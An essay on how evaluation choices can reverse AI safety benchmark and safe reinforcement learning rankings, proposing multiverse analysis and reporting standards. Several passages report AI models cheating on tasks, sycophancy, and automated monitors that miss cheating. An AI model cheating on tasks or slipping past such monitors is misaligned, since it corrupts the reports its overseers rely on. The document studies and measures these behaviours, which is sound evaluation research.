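In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true share, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of each model's answers. The judge's TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model, which gives an expected score of 0.46. They are 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, which gives 0.60. Even if the first model's true share rose to 0.55, it would still look safer, with a score of 0.49. Equal accuracy on both models is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

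Beyer and colleagues found that such differences occur in practice. They compared two common judges on 5.27 million answers from 25 models, and the gap between the judges varied by up to 24 per cent across models. They warn that this variation can change rankings but do not count how often it reverses them.

They also reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated 87.5 per cent of o1's answers and 78.9 per cent of Claude's as safe, a significant difference (p ≈ .004). Human reviewers rated 92 and 90 per cent as safe, which cut o1's lead from 8.6 percentage points to 2, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ .38). Both p-values were calculated as if the two sets of answers were independent, but the models answered the same prompts, so a paired test would have been more suitable.

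Rewriting the definition of harm given to an LLM judge may affect its verdicts less than expected. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that their verdicts rarely changed when the definition conflicted with the standard of safety they already applied. An analyst who varies the definition should therefore check some labels by hand, because the judge may not have applied the new one.

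### How the test asks the question

Changing how a question is asked requires collecting new answers from the models being tested. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as open questions. The models scored 4.8 points safer on the open questions in a test of social bias, and 19.6 points safer in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a model judged the open answers while a program extracted the multiple-choice ones.

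In the main study, six models answered either directly or through a scaffold, a program that organises several calls to a model. One scaffold split each question into parts and often dropped the answer options. On the sycophancy test, this scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. The six models' direct scores on that test ranged from 11 to 49 per cent, so a relative shift of 35.6 points could reverse almost any lead Opus might have had over Llama 4.

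Gringras also plotted specification curves, so this study is one of the closest in the field to a multiverse analysis. Of the 29 choices listed in the plan, the primary curve varies three, across 18 universes, and an exploratory curve varies nine, across 384. Because the set of models is one of the choices, these curves show the effect of scaffolds, not how the models rank.

Instructions to the tested model can matter even more. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions. The average cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent under the strictest warning, but four models cheated more. The 1,518 records amount to one run per combination of model, exercise and instructions, so a single run changes a model's rate by more than 4 points, and a small increase could be chance.

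Some changes that look harmless also affect the results. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) reports an audit of safety tests that combine text and images, with predictions written down in advance. One prediction was that rewording the instruction would change the AUROC (the probability that a model scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one) by at most 0.03, but for one small model it ranged from 0.800 to 0.859. Another was that 95 per cent of individual scores would agree within 0.05 when computed on two different graphics processors, but only 37 to 41 per cent did. A record of each universe should therefore include the hardware.

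### How much each kind of harm counts

Averaging over prompts gives the most weight to the categories with the most prompts. Copyright makes up 100 of HarmBench's 400 prompts, and Zhang found that the share of copyright answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points between versions of the judge's instructions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall share ranges from 5.7 to 17.6 per cent, and copyright accounts for about 10 points of that 12-point range. It would account for fewer than 6 if the seven categories had equal weights. These contributions are approximate because the published category averages do not quite match the overall rates.

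An analyst can test many weightings at once. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) ranks four judge models on three measures of inconsistency and recomputes the ranking with 2,000 random sets of weights. GPT-5.4-mini came first in nearly every draw because it did best on all three measures. Last place depended on the weights and on how the researchers counted one judge's replies when their program could not read them. The same procedure would work for models and harm categories.

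If one model does better than another on every measure, no weighting can reverse their order. The security startup Gray Swan publishes scores of this kind in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where lower is better:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

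These three models rank in the same order under any weighting of the three measures, but a fourth measure could change that order. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's newest models are among the strongest on the tracker's test of resistance to hidden instructions.

### Refusals and invalid results

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful prompts, much as a robot that never moves can avoid all safety violations. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report refusals of harmless prompts alongside safety. On 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, they estimate that o1 responded properly to 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 222 (p ≈ .12). As in safe reinforcement learning, a ranking could set a cutoff for harm and order the models under it by helpfulness.

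Gringras compared two ways of recognising a refusal: a language model judge and a rule that searches for typical refusal phrases. Using the rule would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. This is strong evidence that the scoring method can change a conclusion, though those findings were not rankings of models.

Researchers also need a rule for handling invalid results. In the study by Kouremetis, models passed an average of 41.5 per cent of the exercises, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' results up to fivefold and others' much less, so a ranking by ability could depend on whether passes obtained by cheating count.

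### Leaderboards and what they publish

Even a sound test can produce a misleading leaderboard if developers choose which results appear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. Chatbot Arena's operators let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they chose. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and experiments on the real leaderboard also produced large gains.

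The same selection can make a model look safer than it is, although Chatbot Arena itself does not measure safety. Picking the best checkpoint after testing has the same effect. If ten versions of a model all have a true rate of harmful responses of 5 per cent, and each is tested on a separate set of 400 prompts, the lowest measured rate will be about 3.3 per cent on average.

Gray Swan states that it tests each new release and publishes every result. This prevents selection among its own results, but not among the versions a developer tries before release. Its cheating benchmark, which covers 20 models, shows how many choices lie behind one percentage:

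| Part of the test | Given on the overview page or by Faisal | Left open there |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with private items | How Gray Swan chose them |
| Sampling | Five repeats of each variant | Variants per scenario and the models' settings |
| Judge | General descriptions of cheating | Who or what labels a run, and with what error rate |
| Aggregate | Mean of the 25 scenarios | Why scenarios, and not environments, count equally |

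Gray Swan has a separate methodology page, where readers should look for the missing details.

Each scenario has a weight of 4 per cent in the mean, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4.0 per cent. That is more than the 3.3 percentage points between GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranks first with 0.8 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which tie for fifth with 4.1 per cent. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5. The order near the top is therefore much less certain than the gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.8 per cent.

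Cheating is also difficult to label. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its cheating rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. On Meta's HackBench, which asks models to find the exact commands an agent used to cheat, the best model had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100 (杨, 2026, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*). F1 combines the share of cheating found with the share of accusations that are correct. This score is not the error rate of a monitor like AISI's, because labelling a whole run is easier than finding one command. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a monitor's judgment by building detectable opportunities to cheat into its tasks, though such a test only measures the kinds of cheating its builder planted.

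The industry consortium MLCommons grades a model in its AILuminate benchmark by comparing its number of harmful responses with those of several small open models. If MLCommons chose safer models for this comparison, grades could fall even though no tested model had changed. Outsiders can study only part of the benchmark, because MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps the 12,000 official ones private.

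A ranking can stay the same across dataset choices because the benchmark measures something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. On such a benchmark, the most capable model could rank first in every universe of the analysis without being the safest.

### A small multiverse from stored answers

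An analyst could start by collecting ten answers from each of six models to each of 400 prompts, which gives 24,000 stored answers. Two judge models, each using three versions of the instructions, would then produce six sets of labels. This would take 144,000 judgments but no training.

| Choice | Options | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Two | New labels |
| Judge instructions | Three versions with the same definition of harm | New labels |
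| Prompts | All, or without those that reviewers consider harmless | Recalculation |
| Category weights | Equal per prompt or equal per category | Recalculation |
| Unreadable verdicts | Dropped or counted as harmful | Recalculation |
| Wording or format of the prompts | Several | New answers |
| Instructions to the tested model, or a scaffold | Several | New answers |
| Randomness of the answers | Several | New answers |

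The first five choices give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 universes. The analyst can compute all 48 for each of two outcomes, the share of harmful answers and the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer, and report the two multiverses separately. To estimate noise, the analyst can resample the prompts, using the same draw in every universe and for every model.

Stored answers are suitable only if no judge affected which answers were collected. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that some procedures stop as soon as a judge reports a harmful answer. A second judge then sees only the answers collected up to that point. The analyst should therefore collect all ten answers to every prompt and save them in full.

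Human labels for a random sample of each model's answers would allow a correction for uneven judge errors. Solving the earlier formula for the true share gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{score} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

In the example with scores of 0.46 and 0.60, the correction gives 0.5 for both models, but it needs many human labels. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers for each new method. If half of those were harmful, errors in estimating the true and false positive rates would alone give the first model's corrected share a margin of error of about 13 points. With 1,000 answers, the margin would be about 4 points, which is still too wide to separate most of the leading models on a close leaderboard.

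## Reporting a multiverse and judging someone else's

Anyone can check a single ranking by repeating the analysis, but checking several hundred is only practical if the analyst documents how each was produced. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) lists selective choice of universes and the lack of standard reporting among the persistent problems in this kind of research. The guide by Short et al. covers most of what a report needs, and benchmarks add a few requirements.

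### The contents of a report

| Part of the report | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every choice, its options and the reasons for them | Whether the options are defensible and whether a common one is missing |
| Excluded options and combinations, with reasons | Whether the exclusions favour one algorithm |
| The default universe | How typical the headline ranking is |
| Reward and cost for every seed | Whether a reversal is larger than the noise |
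| Specification curve | Which options go with which results |
| Share of reversals for each choice | Which choices matter most |
| Code that regenerates every universe | Whether the results are correct, and what another option would do |

Short et al. ask analysts to explain their exclusions, because the exclusions limit what the analysis can show. They also ask analysts to state their aim at the outset, which may be to measure how much the results vary, find the choices responsible, or draw a conclusion about the effect itself. If computing limits forced the analyst to sample universes or approximate some results, the report should disclose that too.

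The default universe is the one the analyst would have published alone. For a benchmark, this is usually the builders' own settings.

A report needs more than averages, because a favourable seed can decide a close comparison. In *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis*, Poldrack compared two classifiers on 50 synthetic datasets with 1,000 seeds each. Their average accuracies were 0.7276 and 0.7280, but with the right seed either one could beat the other by almost 10 per cent. Poldrack calls searching for such seeds "seed-hacking". It is harder if the analyst fixes the list of seeds in advance and publishes the result for each.

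Simson and colleagues went further than most in reporting their fairness multiverse. On a companion website, readers can pick any model and see how its fairness score changes with the evaluation method. The code and unrounded data are in a public repository. A similar page for a safe learning benchmark could let readers set the cost limit and tolerance and see the resulting ranking.

### Counting the reversals each choice causes

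Rewolinski and colleagues measure the importance of a choice by comparing universes that differ only in that choice. The same comparison works for rank reversals. For choice $i$, the share is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{reversals among pairs of universes that differ only in choice } i}{\text{all pairs of universes that differ only in choice } i}.$$

The eight universes calculated from the SafetyGymnasium scores contain four such pairs for each choice:

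| Choice | Pairs with a different winner | Pairs that reverse BC-Safe and CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 1.0 or 1.1 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Mean or median cost | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 15 or 21 tasks | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Like total effects, the shares in a column can add up to more than 100 per cent. CDT overtakes BC-Safe only when the analyst uses both the mean and the looser pass mark, so the change in ranking counts towards the shares of both choices. In a study with new training runs, the table should also have a row for reruns of the same universe with new seeds.

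Many analysts instead fit a regression to the results and use its coefficients to measure how much each choice matters. Rewolinski and colleagues found that such a regression explained about 82 per cent of the variation in the fertility multiverse of Steegen et al., but only 49 per cent in the hurricane multiverse. Counting reversals avoids the problem of poor fit because it requires no model.

### One good figure

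A figure comparing CDT with BC-Safe could have three panels, one above the other, in which each horizontal position is one universe.

Each dot in the top panel is one universe and shows CDT's reward minus BC-Safe's, sorted from lowest to highest, with a bar for the 95 per cent interval over seeds. The dot is solid if CDT ranks higher and hollow if BC-Safe does. The middle panel shows the normalised cost of both algorithms, with a line at 1. The bottom panel has the usual rows of ticks for the options. A thin vertical line through all three panels marks the default universe, and a narrow strip beside the top panel shows ten reruns of that universe on the same scale.

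Short et al. also mark the baseline and draw intervals in their example. They caution that a specification curve does not naturally show the order of processing steps. To show the order here, the analyst can add one row for "filter first" and another for "label first".

The ticks can show at a glance why a result reverses. Poldrack fitted 48 models of how bill length and bill depth vary together in penguins. Most models gave a positive relationship and some a negative one, and the ticks showed that every negative result came from a model that left out species. Within each species, longer bills are deeper, but the relationship reverses when the species are pooled.

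With many universes, the figure becomes too wide to read. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) spreads 960 combinations over six figures, one for each pairing of learning algorithm type and statistical test. For a safe learning benchmark, one figure per cost limit would be a sensible split.

### Signs of a misleading multiverse

An analyst can choose the universes in a multiverse to reach a particular result just as easily as they can choose a single analysis. Omi and colleagues drew 8,000 random subsets of their datasets and searched for ones that favoured particular algorithms. For each of three algorithms, they found a subset of 10 to 12 datasets on which it came first by a clear margin on both of their summary scores. The size of these subsets would not have looked suspicious, because one influential paper in the field used 12 datasets for its continuous-control tests.

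The visible sign of selective reporting is a gap in the list of options. If a DSRL multiverse includes SafetyGymnasium limits of 20, 40 and 80 but not the limit of 10 used in several later papers, the analyst should explain why. A dated preregistration helps because, as Nießl and colleagues point out, readers of a benchmark study cannot otherwise check when its authors made their choices. But a preregistration cannot reveal a multiverse that someone ran and never published. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, warn that researchers may leave out multiverses that do not support their conclusion.

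Honest teams also disagree about what to include, so a gap is not proof of bad faith. Rohrer and colleagues describe one such dispute, about teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets and concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues doubted some of the choices, ran their own analysis on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

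Near-duplicates can inflate support without any intent to mislead. Suppose that BC-Safe leads at a cost limit of 20 and CDT at 40. Adding limits of 38 and 42 would raise CDT's share of first places from a half to three quarters, although they test almost nothing new. In a specification curve, near-duplicates tend to form tight clusters of almost equal results. Short et al. recommend measuring and reporting how similar the processed datasets are, so that readers don't mistake overlap for robustness. For filtered versions of DSRL, a simple measure would be the share of trajectories that two versions have in common.

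Some authors test the alternatives only on their own method, as in the sweep of DexDICE's filter setting. Such a sweep can show that the method is stable, but rival methods might have gained more from the same changes. Readers can spot this problem when a sensitivity plot has a single curve or shows every rival as a flat line at its default score. Tuning all the methods can reverse a ranking. Across 49 datasets, the offline method IQL ranked below BCQ with settings based on the original papers, but above it after Omi and colleagues tuned both.

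Another common substitute for a multiverse is a sweep that changes one choice at a time. With five choices of three options each, it covers only 11 of 243 universes, and it can miss every reversal. Suppose the default for the SafetyGymnasium scores is 21 tasks, the median cost and a pass mark of 1.0, under which BC-Safe wins. BC-Safe still wins if only the task list, the summary or the pass mark changes, but it loses in three of the four universes that change two or three of them together. Readers can recognise such a sweep by its results table, where every row differs from the default in exactly one entry. According to *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), a sensitivity analysis often checks that one assumption does not bias the outcome, while a multiverse analysis shows how much researchers' freedom to choose affects the outcome.

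The last fault is to present the median or most common result as the truth. Rohrer and colleagues call the belief that a result is more likely to be correct because more universes produce it the "illusion of probability". In the penguin example, the share of positive results depends partly on Poldrack's inclusion of two ways of modelling species and only one way of leaving it out. Wording such as "CDT leads in 80 per cent of universes and is therefore probably better" is a clear sign of this mistake.

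Median ranks can give an order that occurs in no universe. If three universes rank three algorithms as ABC, BCA and CAB, each algorithm has a median rank of 2, so all three tie, although no single universe has a tie.

The alternative is to treat every result that occurs at least once as possible. This avoids the illusion but makes the conclusion depend on the least justified universe in the set, so it works only if every universe is justified.

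### A fixed protocol or reported variation

One response to all this freedom is to remove it. Jackson and colleagues, who criticised undocumented tuning in the simulator, propose a fixed protocol for offline reinforcement learning. They define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each setting, and the ranges must stay the same on every dataset. The researcher then follows these steps:

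1. Draw settings at random from the ranges and train a policy with each (20 policies in their experiments).
2. Test each policy on many episodes and save the scores.
3. Simulate an engineer with a limited test budget. A program takes eight of the policies, tests them one episode at a time using the saved scores, and picks the one that looks best.
4. Record the true average reward of that policy, repeat the simulation many times, and plot the result against the number of test episodes.

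For safe learning, the program would also have to estimate each policy's cost and reject those that appear to exceed the limit.

The strongest argument for a fixed protocol is that without one, scores from different papers are not comparable, because they partly reflect how much each team tuned. A fixed protocol also takes the decision away from the people with the most to gain from it.

With a shared standard, one arbitrary choice can decide every ranking. If all DSRL papers used the mean cost over the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks and a strict pass mark, BC-Safe would usually beat CDT, and the agreement between papers would look like replication. Researchers may also adapt their methods to the standard. Jackson and colleagues tested three model-based algorithms, which learn a simulation of the task. The algorithms' creators had tested them only on simulated walking and running robots. On all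 the other kinds of task, none of the three did better than sixth out of ten or beat plain behaviour cloning.

Jackson and colleagues recommend nine varied datasets as a starting point, partly to prevent this. Nine is still a small number, given that even random subsets of 25 datasets had a different winner from the full benchmark about 10 per cent of the time in the study by Omi and colleagues.

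The other side wants researchers to report the variation. Steegen et al. hoped that looking beyond a single processed dataset would become standard practice. The book chapter *The many worlds of analysis* argues that the true model is almost never known, so a credible result should hold under different reasonable models. A fixed protocol does not help meet that standard, because it makes everyone use the same model without making that model more likely to be right.

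Reporting variation takes many more training runs. The DSRL plan described earlier needs 18 times as many as a single version of the data. The results may also show no single best algorithm, which can be the correct answer. Omi and colleagues found that no algorithm was best on every kind of data, so they trained a program to recommend three algorithms based on a dataset's features. The recommendations included the best algorithm on 63 per cent of datasets, compared with 47 per cent for the three algorithms that did best overall.

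Rohrer and colleagues, including Gelman, who also co-wrote the Steegen et al. paper, raise a harder objection. They warn that every researcher may build a different multiverse, which would bring back the problem of comparability. They also discuss a case in which many of the analyses addressed different questions, so the multiverse exaggerated the uncertainty. They consider the method valuable, especially for criticising studies, but advise against taking it too seriously.

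Combining the two approaches seems better than using either alone. The maintainers of a benchmark could fix one default universe that every paper must report and a short list of alternatives that every paper must also run. Scores would then be comparable, and authors could not choose alternatives that suit their method. With 38 tasks, three cost limits and three seeds, a new algorithm needs at most 342 training runs for the default data and another 342 for each alternative dataset. If authors also publish the reward and cost of every test episode, the maintainers can vary the scoring themselves with very little computation.

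Parts of this already exist. Jackson and colleagues fix the procedure but plot the results for a range of test budgets. Nießl and colleagues call for more standard guidance and for reporting the alternatives that remain. They also suggest hiding the methods' names from the analysts until the study ends. Omi and colleagues have released every trained policy and a leaderboard that accepts new results, so others can rescore old policies when the rules change. The maintainers' list would still be somebody's choice, but it would be public and they could revise it in numbered versions.

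### Questions for a reader with only a published table

These questions run from the cheapest to answer to the most expensive.

1. Is any leading algorithm's cost close to the limit? If it is between about 0.9 and 1.1, noise or a small tolerance could change the order. This takes a few seconds.
2. How many seeds are behind each score, and what do the ± values measure? The caption should answer both.
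3. Does the same algorithm lead after a simple recalculation? If the table lists each task, the reader can leave out one task at a time, count the safe tasks, and try another pass mark in a spreadsheet.
4. Did every method get the same data, cost limit and tuning effort? This requires reading the methods section and often the appendix.
5. Do other papers rank the same two algorithms in the same order? The reader should first check that the scores are not copies of each other.
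6. Does the order hold for individual seeds and cost limits? The authors may have these results on file, so it is worth asking for them.
7. Does the order survive one different filter? Retraining the top two algorithms on eight tasks with three seeds, at a single cost limit, takes 48 runs.
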